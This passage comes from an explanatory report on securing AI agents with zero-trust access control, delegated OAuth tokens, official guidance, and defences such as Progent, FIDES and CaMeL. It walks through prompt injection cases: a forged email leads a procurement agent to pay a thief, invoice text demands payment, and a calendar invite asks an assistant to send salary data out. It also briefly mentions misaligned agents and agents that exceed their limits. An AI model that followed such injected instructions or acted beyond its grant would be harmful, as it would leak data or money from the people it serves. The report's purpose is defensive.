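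Smaller segments are safer but take more work to maintain. Some old systems can't communicate with a gateway of their own, so companies often put one gateway in front of a whole data centre. Rose and colleagues warn that such a gateway may not protect each system individually. In the Five Eyes customer-support example, a single gateway in front of all three agents would not have stopped the attacker from moving from the support agent to the agents that handled billing and refunds.

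### Approved destinations

The checks described so far protect the company's systems from incoming requests. Outbound rules limit where an agent can send data. The strictest useful rule blocks every destination that isn't on an allow list. A procurement agent's list might include the bank, the email service, a file-sharing service and the websites of regular suppliers.

Such a list stops an agent from sending contracts to an unknown server. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also suggest human approval for outbound connections where a mistake would be serious. A company could ask for approval only the first time an agent contacts a new destination, since approving every connection would be impractical for an agent that reads hundreds of web pages a day.

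The safety of an approved destination depends on who can receive data through it. The bank is a fairly safe entry on the list because it alone controls what happens to data sent there. The file-sharing service is less safe because the company shares it with thousands of other customers, and a thief can open an account in a few minutes. If all customers use the same web address, a rule that allows the address lets the agent copy the company's contracts into anyone's account.

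A service that fetches content from any address a user supplies can also send data to that address, as approved Microsoft services did in EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

A company can narrow the rule to cover only its own account at the file-sharing service, but the gateway must then be able to see which account a request concerns. Rose and colleagues note that much of a company's traffic may be encrypted so that only details such as its source and destination are visible. In that case, the company has to enforce the rule somewhere it can read the request, such as in the tool that uploads files. It can also remove fetching services from the list, or keep confidential documents away from agents that use them, though an assistant without the company's documents may not be useful enough to keep.

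### The same request for a bad reason

Zero trust checks whether a principal may take an action. It doesn't establish why the agent is taking it.

Suppose supplier 4471 emails to say it has changed banks, and the agent asks to pay $18,400 into the new account. In one version of the story the email is genuine, and in another a thief wrote it. Write the policy engine's decision as

D = g(i, w, a, r, c)

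where i is the agent's identity, w the state of its server, a the action, r the resource and c the context. In both versions, the same agent makes the same request from the same server at the same time of day. If all five inputs are equal, D must be equal too. The company can make g stricter, but any rule that blocks the theft on this evidence will also block the genuine payment.

Stronger proof that the agent's software is intact won't distinguish the two cases either. The Five Eyes guidance recommends that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code, which would help against an intruder who had altered the software. But an agent tricked by a misleading email into paying a thief would still pass the test, because the email doesn't change its code. A misaligned agent would pass too, because the fault is in the model the company chose to install.

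Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with an employee's valid credentials and company computer, or an employee who turns malicious, may still reach whatever that employee's account is allowed to reach. In a short passage from 2020, they also foresaw that an attacker might trick a software agent that helps run the zero-trust system into granting wider access or performing a task on the attacker's behalf. Such an agent is an example of Hardy's confused deputy, with authority over the access rules. The passage proposes no specific remedy.

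Zero trust limits the damage a deceived agent can do. An agent that can pay only approved suppliers, up to $25,000, can't empty the company's account because of one malicious email. A thief who wants more has to find an agent with greater authority, which is a good reason to have few such agents.

### Would more context close the gap?

In principle, a well-informed engine might tell the two payments in the example apart, because c can stand for anything the company knows. To do so, the engine would need additional facts that differ between the honest request and the harmful one, and it would have to get them from a source the attacker doesn't influence.

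Rose and colleagues discuss past behavior more than any other kind of context. An engine that uses the requester's recent history compares the request with a baseline, as insider-threat monitoring does, but it can also refuse the request or require further proof of identity. Their examples of unusual behavior are a personnel clerk who opens more than 100 employee records in a day instead of the usual 20 to 30, and an accountant who logs in at midnight from an unfamiliar location.

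They also claim that history can help against an attacker who stays close to normal behavior, but their examples all describe obvious departures from normal. History is useful for detecting bulk theft, but it offers little help in detecting a single payment to a single supplier.

Business records are more promising. Before approving the payment, the engine could check whether it matches a purchase order, whether the goods arrived, and how long the supplier's bank details have been on file. If the details changed 20 minutes ago, the engine could hold the payment until someone phones the supplier. These checks don't require information about what the agent read or why it acted. They would probably stop most simple invoice fraud, and companies had them long before they had agents.

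Checking an agent's payments against purchase orders and delivery records works only if those records are independent of the agent. If the same agent can create purchase orders and confirm deliveries, an email that misleads it about a payment may also lead it to create the records that justify the payment. Many of an agent's actions also have no record to check against. If the agent sends a supplier a summary of a contract, no database lists which sentences belong in the summary, and one that reveals a competitor's prices looks much like one that doesn't.

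The engine could also require the agent to state its purpose. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. A stated purpose can expose an agent that says it is summarizing invoices and then tries to pay one. But the statement comes from the same model that read the thief's email. "Paying this week's invoices" would accurately describe both payments to supplier 4471, and the agent might sincerely give that purpose for each.

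The origin of the instruction is the fact that differs most reliably. Booth and colleagues propose tracking the origin of prompts and data and using it to inform decisions about an agent's actions. The standard design lacks this information because an ordinary enforcement point receives the request without the emails behind it. Tracking origins would still miss a misaligned agent acting without any outside instruction. It also wouldn't settle the case of supplier 4471, where only the phone call can distinguish the genuine email from the forged one because both come from outside the company.

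More context therefore closes the gap for some actions and narrows it for others. It works best where the company has an independent record of what should happen. A company could reasonably let an agent pay invoices under these checks, for example, before letting it write freely to suppliers.

### How far official guidance has adapted

The Five Eyes guidance is the most concrete official attempt to apply zero trust to agents. It recommends deciding each request centrally, requiring fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged action, and having credentials expire when the job is complete. It also advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, which would rule out letting a procurement agent make payments.

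NIST is still working out how to apply zero-trust principles to AI agents. In a February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public about this and about how a company can limit an agent to the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The planned project covers agents within organizations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

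In an August blog post, NIST noted that companies can already issue narrowly limited tokens to agents, but that a modern authorization system doesn't by itself fix overly broad access. Someone still has to decide what access each agent needs. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a further NIST post on agent identity, followed in October.

More detailed requirements may come from NIST's control overlays. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is NIST's general catalogue of protective measures, and an overlay adapts it to a particular kind of system. In August 2025, NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents that work together. It hoped to issue the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, and to address the subjects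 one at a time.

NIST's overlay project began with predictive AI, which produces forecasts or classifications. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), released in January, is an annotated outline for discussion. In early December 2026 it was still the newest document on the project's page, and both agent overlays were only proposals. The page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name doesn't mean the project has moved on to more advanced systems.

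On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and possible defences, with comments open until 18 December. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gives voluntary advice on incidents in which agents exceed their limits during training or testing. Its definition of such incidents excludes actions that an attacker prompted, so it would not cover the forged email to the procurement agent.

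Organizations are also still introducing zero trust for their human users. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the zero-trust plans of 22 civilian agencies. Its report, *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), found that by August only five had fully addressed the guidance it checked. Officials cited shortages of staff and money, among other reasons. The audit covered plans, and agencies with incomplete plans have still put some protections in place. But a policy engine can't apply the right rules to an agent that nobody has listed, and GAO told several departments, including Agriculture, Education and Energy, to finish identifying the actors on their own systems.

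## How can an agent's authority be tied to the person it acts for?

Maria Okafor asks the procurement agent to go through this week's invoices. When the agent opens the invoice archive, the archive could apply Okafor's permissions, the agent's own, or some combination of the two. The choice determines what the agent can access and whose name goes in the log.

### Three ways to give an agent access

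The quickest way to get an agent working is to let it sign in as Okafor. This is called impersonation, because the agent acts under her identity and other systems can't tell the two apart. It can do everything she can do, including things unrelated to invoices. NIST's *Back to the Future*, the August post on agent identity, reports that it has quickly become common for people to give agents their passwords. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop, under the employee's account, has much the same powers even if nobody shared a password.

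The company could instead give the agent a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If 200 employees use the agent, its account needs every permission that any of their jobs requires. That makes the agent a confused deputy, and an intern could use it to look up everyone's salaries.

Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and Okafor grants it part of her authority for a particular job.

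| Arrangement | What the agent can do | Who appears in the log | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor's login | Everything Okafor can | Okafor | Change her password |
| Shared service account | Everything any user might need | The agent | Cut it off for all 200 users |
| Own identity and a grant | Only what the grant covers, within both parties' rights | Both | Cancel the grant |

### A token with two names

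The usual basis for delegation is OAuth, the standard that lets one app use a person's account in another without learning the password. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, finds that OAuth already works well when one company controls both the agent and its tools. The paper recommends an "on behalf of" pattern:

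1. Okafor signs in to the company's authorization server and approves a request to read invoices until 17:00.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the server.
3. The server issues an access token that names both of them.
4. The agent presents the token to the invoice archive, which checks it before returning anything.

In simplified form, the token might contain:

> sub: Maria Okafor
>
> act: procurement agent
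>
> aud: finance server
>
> scope: read invoices
>
> exp: 17:00 today

Each line is a claim, and the server signs the whole set so the agent can't alter it. The "sub" (subject) claim identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and the "act" (actor) claim identifies the agent. The finance server can copy both names into its log without relying on the agent to report them accurately.

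In step 2, the agent needs its own credential. SPIFFE, a framework for identifying software, can supply one that expires quickly and renews automatically. It relies on the company's infrastructure to confirm which program is running where. South points out that an outside company can't see that infrastructure, so a SPIFFE identity is hard to use between companies.

The authorization server can also bind the access token to the agent's identity. A thief who copied such a token couldn't use it from another machine, whereas the stolen Drift tokens worked for whoever held them.

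The agent may reach the finance server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP originally had no authentication. Under its July 2026 authorization rules, each token is valid for only one tool server, which checks the token outside the model. Okafor's token for the finance server would therefore fail at the personnel database.

These rules cover only the link between the agent and the tool server. When South's paper appeared in October 2025, developers often wrote custom code for the next link, where the tool server signs in to a system such as Salesforce. If that code uses one powerful service account, the intern could again get the salaries through the agent, even though the agent's token was properly limited.

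*Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers in which more than 40% offered tools without authentication. The surveyors also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### The overlap of three sets of rights

A token with two names still leaves open which of the two parties' rights count. The safest rule is to require both, and the grant as well:

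E = U ∩ A ∩ G

An action is within the agent's effective authority only if the user may take it, the company allows this agent to take it, and the grant for this task covers it.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a framework, developed at a Huawei research center, that includes a similar rule. The framework checks every action against the agent's identity and the authority the agent has inherited. It adds these checks to the company's existing rules for employees, so the company can keep those rules.

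Suppose Okafor may read invoices and pay suppliers up to $25,000. Today she has allowed the procurement agent only to read invoices. The agent passes the work to a finance sub-agent, which the company permits to read invoices and make payments. The sub-agent gets a new token that still names Okafor as the subject, records that the sub-agent is acting for the procurement agent, and keeps the scope at "read invoices".

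One invoice contains text demanding immediate payment, and the sub-agent tries to send $18,400. The payment service on the finance server compares the request with all three sets.

| Question | Read the invoice | Pay $18,400 |
|---|---|---|
| May Okafor do this? | Yes | Yes |
| May the sub-agent do this? | Yes | Yes |
| Does today's grant cover it? | Yes | No |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

If the sub-agent requests a token that covers payments, the authorization server should refuse, because a hand-over may narrow a grant but never widen it.

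In the similar case that Surapani and colleagues described, the payment went through because the first agent never told the sub-agent that the job was read-only. Here the limit is in the token, so the sub-agent can't exceed it even if nobody tells it the job is read-only.

This works properly only if the payment service looks up Okafor's current rights. If at noon her manager withdraws her right to make payments, U shrinks immediately. But Ibrahim and Li note that a token's contents are fixed once the server issues it. A service that relies on the token alone could keep honouring a right she no longer has.

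#### What the rule can and can't stop

The rule prevents low-privileged users from borrowing an agent's authority. An intern who asks for salaries gets nothing, because salaries aren't in the intern's U. The insider who asks the software-update agent to clear the firewall logs fails for the same reason. If something goes wrong, the log records which agent acted and for whom, and Okafor can show that she had approved only reading.

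The rule doesn't stop the forged email about supplier 4471. If Okafor has told the agent to pay the week's invoices, a payment to the thief's account passes all three checks.

Siu and colleagues explain that the same action can be legitimate or a breach depending on whose instruction led to it. None of the three sets records the source of the instruction, so the company would need a further rule based on that source.

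A more detailed grant would help. NIST points to an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows narrower permissions than "make payments". Okafor could use it to approve a payment of a specific amount to a specific account. But she would then have to look up the account and check the amount herself, which is much of the work she wanted the agent to do.

### Ending a grant on time

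Okafor's token expires at 17:00, so a thief cannot use it after that. Before then, though, an agent that makes ten requests a second could make 36,000 in an hour. South therefore suggests limiting the number of operations as well as the time. With a limit of 50 requests, a hijacked agent could read no more than 50 invoices, however fast it worked.

An agent can go back to the authorization server for a narrower token to give its sub-agent, a step OAuth calls token exchange. This takes time, but the server stays in control. Other token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the holder add restrictions without contacting a server, and nobody further down the chain can remove them. But if Okafor wants to cancel the grant, there may be no quick way to revoke tokens that agents have already narrowed and passed on.

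Even with ordinary tokens, cancellation can take effect slowly. Suppose Okafor cancels her grant at 14:10. A service that checks each request with the authorization server will reject the next one, but a service that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept the token until 17:00. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets the authorization server notify other systems that support it almost immediately. South still calls revocation largely unsolved. Until that changes, tokens that last ten minutes are a sensible precaution, because a service that misses a cancellation will then accept the token for at most ten more minutes.

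### How much do agent frameworks provide?

Developers usually build agents with a framework, which is ready-made software for connecting models to tools. *Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, examines how well four frameworks and standards limit an agent that an attacker controls. Its two authors work for VotalAI, which sells software for governing agents.

They assume the worst case, in which the attacker chooses everything the model writes. They consider four threats: an agent that misuses its authority, a stolen token, an agent that gains permissions its task doesn't need, and a compromised sub-agent.

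The researchers first built a simple system that gave every sub-agent the same broad token and let the model decide what was allowed. All four attacks on it succeeded. They then ran a similar scenario in LangGraph, a popular framework, using a script in place of the model to test what the framework itself would block. They also inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorization rules.

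LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen blocked none of the four threats by default. MCP gave partial protection against stolen tokens and none against the other three threats. According to the paper, a separate audit found the same about LangGraph's defaults. Developers can add their own controls, so agents built with these frameworks are not necessarily defenceless. The paper also acknowledges that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

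The researchers also compared nine existing standards and token formats, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, with eight requirements for a well-governed system.

| Requirement | How many of the nine fully provide it |
|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a person | 3 |
| Hand-overs that can only narrow authority | 2 |
| Tokens that work only for their holder | 3 |
| Short-lived credentials | 5 |
| Automatic replacement of keys | 1 |
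| Prompt revocation | 0 |
| A complete log that resists tampering | 0 |
| Decisions made outside the model | 3 |

These ratings are the researchers' interpretation of the specifications, and some are doubtful because the paper's two tables disagree about whether MCP partly covers key replacement, revocation and logging. But the broader finding that a company has to combine several standards doesn't depend on those entries.

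#### The broker

To show that the parts can work together, the researchers wrote a broker of about 160 lines of code that sits between agents and their tools. At each hand-over, the broker issues a narrower token bound to the receiving agent, and it checks that token before every tool call. It stopped all four attacks in their tests, withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. As the researchers had expected, an attacker who could present the victim agent's identity could still use that agent's stolen token.

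In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised sub-agent with a broad token could reach all 8,100 actions in the test environment. With the broker, it could reach 1.5 on average. This follows almost directly from the design, because the broker allows only the actions in the grant and the simulated grants were tiny. The result shows that the code works, but if a company writes generous grants, a compromised sub-agent will be able to reach many more actions.

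The claim to have stopped the misuse of authority also needs qualification. The paper defines this threat as an authorized agent acting toward an attacker's goal. The broker checks a token's signature, holder and limits, and whether anyone has revoked it, but a payment to a thief that falls within the grant would pass all these checks. The broker does keep a hijacked agent inside its grant, which is the paper's stated goal.

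Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop. A company's requests would also have to cross a network, but the delay should still be small compared with the time a model takes to respond. The researchers expect the main burden to be running the identity system. They haven't yet tested the broker with a live model or built it into any of the frameworks.

### What NIST has asked and done

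In their February concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose testing existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, to find out which ones companies should use and how. NIST would build an example in its laboratory from commercial products and publish a practice guide.

Many of the paper's questions concern delegation. They include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for a single task, how to link that identity to a human's when the human approves an action, and how to prevent people from later denying that they authorized an action.

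The intersection rule does not determine whether a user is entitled to see the result when an agent combines data from several sources. Okafor may be allowed to open each of 50 supplier contracts, but a table ranking all 50 by profit margin could be far more sensitive than any single contract.

Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, describes a submission from two industry coalitions to a comment period that closed on 2 April. The coalitions want organizations to be able to reconstruct failures and distinguish what the human intended from what the agent did. A group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), replying to a separate NIST request about agent security, warned that users expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing.

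In its August post, NIST drew on the comments to criticize habits such as shared passwords, keys that never expire and too much reliance on human approval. On 15 September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. They apply to tokens in general, including an agent's, but don't settle how an agent should receive authority from a person.

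The laboratory project has moved more slowly. The program for a talk by Galluzzo on 10 November still described it as planned.

### When agents hire agents

South imagines a financial adviser agent that collects a customer's data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single authorization server covers all three companies, so the investment platform needs another way to check that the customer authorized the agent. Engineers are drafting a method in which one company's server accepts a token from another company's server and issues its own token in exchange, which still names the customer and the agent.

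Longer chains also test the rule that authority can only narrow. If G₁ is the original grant and Gₙ is what the last agent receives, then

G₁ ⊇ G₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Gₙ

This forbids agents from adding permissions but doesn't require them to remove any. An agent that isn't sure what its sub-agent will need may pass on everything it has, so the fifth agent in a chain can end up with the same permissions as the first. To prevent this, somebody still has to decide which permissions each job requires.

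### One agent for a whole team

OAuth assumes that an agent acts for one person. South gives the example of a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a group chat. The agent can see salaries because its owner can. If someone in the chat asks about them, it may post figures that most of the group has no right to see.

The natural fix is to extend the intersection of permissions to everyone who will read the answer. No common standard supports this, and it could make the agent close to useless. In a chat with 40 members, one contractor without access to financial data would prevent the agent from discussing the budget with the other 39. New members are also a problem because they can often read messages the agent wrote before they joined.

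The company could have the agent answer sensitive questions privately, using only the rights of the person who asked. This is less convenient than a shared conversation, but the agent then acts for one user under one grant, which existing tools can handle.

### Jobs that nobody can plan

Whoever grants an agent authority has to specify what it is allowed to do, but the permissions it needs may not be clear until it has started the task. In another of South's examples, a marketing analyst tells an agent to shift an advertising budget toward whatever gets the most clicks. The agent could make hundreds of changes within seconds, too many for the analyst to approve individually.

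Asking people for approval more often may reduce security. NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" just to keep working. An agent can also ask for a user's password when it requests help, which would let it impersonate the user. MCP's rules warn against asking for sensitive information this way.

South proposes that the analyst set limits in advance, such as a total budget and a list of approved campaigns, and that the agent request approval only to go beyond them. The request can go to the analyst's phone while the agent continues with other work. Ibrahim and Li likewise think listing every permitted action is impractical and prefer to limit which resources an agent can touch, so that it might, for example, be able to edit proposals but not budgets.

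Limits set in advance are probably the best available compromise for fast or unpredictable work. But an attacker who hijacks the agent can do anything those limits allow, so the total budget should be an amount the company could afford to lose.

### Agents that outlive their jobs

Some jobs take longer than an access token should remain valid. An agent that helps a new employee get started may spend weeks arranging a laptop, a personnel record and benefits. It needs an identity that persists after the manager who started the job has logged out. An attacker who compromises that identity gets access to every system the agent uses for the job, for as long as the identity lasts.

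Revoking the agent's token isn't enough in that case, because an agent that still has an account may be able to get another token. South distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which removes the agent's identity and all its permissions from every connected system. Companies already do this for employees who leave, often with SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts automatically. A draft extension to SCIM would let companies handle agents similarly.

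De-provisioning depends on a registry that lists each agent, its owner and the systems it can use. Many organizations are still far from having one. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa says the US government has no unified system across its agencies for establishing agents' identities.

The registry must also track staff changes. If Okafor moves to another department, her grants should end, and the procurement agent needs a new owner before anyone else uses it. An expiry date on the agent's own registration is a useful backstop because it works even when everybody has forgotten the agent exists. Its owner would have to renew it every few months, a small nuisance that also shows whether anyone still wants the agent.

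## Can access rules take account of where an instruction came from?

Maria Okafor often emails files such as drawings and order forms to suppliers outside the company. When she asks an assistant to send one, every identity and permission check passes. The same checks pass when a stranger's email prompts the assistant to send out the company's internal price list, even if the user, the agent and the grant must all permit the action. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that confining the agent to approved network services doesn't help if email is one of them.

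Siu and colleagues propose four tests for an agent's action: the agent is pursuing an objective the user authorized, the action serves that objective, the instruction behind the action came from an authenticated source, and any data stays within permitted boundaries. The third test is the hardest to apply because nobody can directly see which piece of text made a model choose an action. Siu and colleagues define functions that would supply this information, but they don't claim that anyone can build perfect ones.

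The defences in this section work around the problem. Some check whether an action fits the task, regardless of what prompted the action. Others assume that anything the model has read may have influenced everything it does next.

### Authority and origin

Surapani and colleagues use two graphs, or networks of points joined by arrows, to describe the problem. One traces authority from Okafor and her company to the procurement agent, its sub-agents and the tools. The other traces information, including where each piece of text came from and where it can go.

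A mailbox belongs in the authority graph because the agent needs permission to open it, and in the information graph because it contains text from strangers. The authority graph alone shows a company that the agent may send mail, while the information graph alone shows that a stranger's text reached the agent, which happens whenever anyone asks for an email summary. Surapani and colleagues therefore want the system to check both graphs at each tool call, the last moment before the action takes effect.

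### Rules on tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks every tool call against a short list of rules. If Okafor asks for a summary of this week's invoices in her chat window, the rules might be:

An access policy could let the assistant read invoices dated this week and send chat messages to Maria Okafor, and block every other action.

The rules cover a call's arguments as well as the tool's name, so the agent can message Okafor but nobody else. Ordinary software checks each call against the rules, so the wording of an email can't change which calls are allowed. If the software blocks a call, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the rest of the job.

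Progent takes some account of where an instruction came from without tracking it. A language model writes the first set of rules from Okafor's request and the list of available tools, before the agent has read anything from outside, so a stranger has no influence over those rules.

Often those rules are too narrow. If Okafor asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email, nobody can know which tools it needs until it has opened the email. Progent therefore lets the model propose new rules as the work proceeds, and at that point a stranger's text could influence them. Let C(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. A proposed policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

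C(P′) ⊆ C(P)

so that it allows nothing new. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval, which can come from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. The solver only partly addresses the first problem, because it detects every expansion but whoever approves expansions can still approve a bad one.

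### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, labels data and carries the labels along as a program uses the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in FIDES, a system built at Microsoft.

Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both:

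{Ana, Ben, Chloe} ∩ {Ben, Chloe, Dev} = {Ben, Chloe}

Two rules use the labels. The trusted-action rule permits a consequential tool call only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to make it. The permitted-flow rule allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is on the reader list for each piece of data in the message.

Under the first rule, an ordinary agent that has read one outside email can take no consequential action for the rest of the job, because all its later decisions count as untrusted. The remedy is to keep the email away from the model that makes decisions. Simon Willison proposed a version of this in 2023, in which one model plans and a second, quarantined model reads the outside text.

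CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds labels to that arrangement. Following the account in *CaMeLoT* (2026), it works like this:

1. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan requires someone to read outside text, the quarantined model reads it. This model has no tools.
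4. The interpreter stores the quarantined model's answer with a record of its sources and permitted readers. The planning model never receives the answer.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the company's policy.

An instruction hidden in an email can therefore change an answer, but it can't change the plan.

This makes CaMeL rigid, because the plan can't depend on what the email contains. FIDES is more flexible. Its planner can open a hidden email if it has to, but its later decisions then count as untrusted. The planner can also send the quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether the email requests a meeting. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could treat a yes or no as safe enough to act on, since one word is unlikely to carry an injected instruction.

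*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent work, gives a good reason to be cautious about short answers from outsiders. A short answer limits what an outsider can express, but the outsider may still have no right to decide the matter. For example, if the question is whether someone has approved a draft for release, a single "yes" can send confidential data out of the company.

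### An outside email and an internal file

Suppose Okafor asks an assistant to summarize an email from a supplier. The email contains text asking for the company's price file. This assistant has labels but no quarantined model, so it reads the email itself. It then opens the price file and proposes to send it to the supplier.

| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor's request | Trusted | No restriction |
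| The supplier's email | Untrusted | Okafor and the supplier |
| The price file, as stored | Trusted | Okafor and her purchasing colleagues |
| Everything the assistant has now read | Untrusted | Okafor |

The system lets the assistant open the file because opening it is harmless in itself. The proposal to send it fails the trusted-action rule because the assistant had already read the supplier's email when it decided to send the file. It also fails the permitted-flow rule because the supplier isn't on the file's reader list. The system therefore refuses to send the file, but Okafor still gets her summary.

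Now suppose the email never arrived, and Okafor herself tells the assistant to send the price file to the supplier. The file, recipient and credential are the same as before, but the decision to send now depends only on trusted data. If the company has configured outgoing messages to satisfy only one of the two rules, the file goes out, and the system correctly treats her request as a deliberate release.

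With a quarantined model, the assistant probably wouldn't have proposed sending the file, because its planner would never have read the email. The summary could still be wrong. Costa and colleagues note that an email might contain instructions to produce an empty summary, which their basic policy would allow.

### A calendar request refused twice

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The assistant is allowed to read the calendar, so its first call succeeds, and the system labels the invitations untrusted. When the assistant then proposes to look up the salary, the system refuses because the task covers only the calendar and the request came from untrusted text. It refuses the outgoing email for similar reasons.

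Neither refusal requires the system to detect that the text is malicious. It then writes a tamper-resistant record of the decision, and the user can confirm the refusal, allow the action once or narrow the permission.

The trace is an illustration, not an experiment. It works only if the check runs where the system has access to both the email's label and the proposed action. A gateway in front of the mail server could check only that the token was valid and the recipient was outside the organization, so it would have to block all mail to outside recipients or let this message through.

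The same review rates ten families of controls against seven requirements for authorizing agents. The worst gap is in controlling what an agent can learn by combining sources, as in the table that ranks 50 supplier contracts by profit margin. No family earned more than a "partial" rating on this requirement. Information-flow control can keep the combined result from the wrong readers, but it can't determine whether the task called for combining the sources.

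There is also no standard way to turn a plain-English request into limits that software can enforce. Progent has a model write the limits, which is somewhat circular if the limits are meant to restrain that same model.

### What the controls take for granted

Zhou and Zhang list the conditions that each kind of control depends on. In simplified form, the relevant ones are:

| Control | What it depends on |
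|---|---|
| Rules on tool calls | Only the right people can widen the rules, and the rules reflect what each tool really does |
| Labelled data inside one agent | The system tracks how each value depends on others, and the rules for releasing data are sound |
| Labels that travel between tasks or agents | Every label is accurate and stays attached |
| Exceptions to the labels | Whoever makes the exception has the authority to do so |

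These conditions can fail without an attack. After an update, a tool may keep its name and inputs but start forwarding data to an outside service. The unchanged rule that permits the tool would then allow a disclosure that nobody approved.

Restrictions can also be lost between systems. In one of the survey's examples, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential issued from it grants general permission to send mail. The mail service would therefore deliver any message to anyone, even though it checks the credential properly.

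A source can also be trusted for some decisions and not others. When an agent emails Alice a summary, a company directory can reliably supply her address, and a retrieved document can supply the facts. If the document also contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would add a recipient, which neither source has the authority to do. Zhou and Zhang propose recording which decisions each source may influence, which a label with only two values can't express.

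Checking each call separately can also miss when several calls together exceed a limit. If Okafor permits the purchase of one printer and the agent hands the job to two sub-agents, each could buy one without exceeding its own limit. The survey's remedy is to have each sub-agent reserve the purchase in a shared record before making it.

### How the defences did in tests

Most of the published results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks. The version Costa and colleagues used had 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on ASB, a benchmark with ten scenarios.

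| Defence and benchmark | Successful attacks, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | 39.9%, 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | 70.3%, 3.9% | About the same |
| FIDES, AgentDojo | 152 attacks, 0 attacks | 84%, 50% |

The systems in all three rows used GPT-4o. The completion figures for FIDES are simple averages across the four AgentDojo settings. Its attack counts leave out cases that the benchmark scored wrongly, in the judgment of Costa and colleagues.

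Progent's results are impressive because Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Most of the protection came from the first set of rules. With no updates, the attack rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. Progent also cut the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted injection fairly well, from 6.8% to 0.5%. The failures on ASB mostly involved attack tools whose names and descriptions were so close to those of legitimate tools that Shi and colleagues doubt a person could have told them apart.

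FIDES stopped every attack, but the test favoured it because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and an attack that arrives through a field wrongly marked as trusted would pass the trusted-action rule.

#### Attackers who adapt

Costa and colleagues used one fixed attack, chosen because it was the most effective against GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues, who designed Progent, tested three kinds of attack tailored to it, and these raised the success rate only slightly. Because they were testing their own system, this is weaker evidence than a test by outsiders motivated to break it.

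Attackers who adapt are less of a problem for this defence than for one that tries to recognize malicious text. If the labels and rules are right, better wording does not help an attacker, because the final check does not interpret the wording. The main uncertainty is how often real companies would get their labels and rules right, which neither benchmark measures.

#### The price in lost work

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same security checks, which cut the basic agent's average completion rate to 42%. FIDES's average was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent. The drop was largest in banking, from 98.8% to 52.5%, largely because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES blocks by design.

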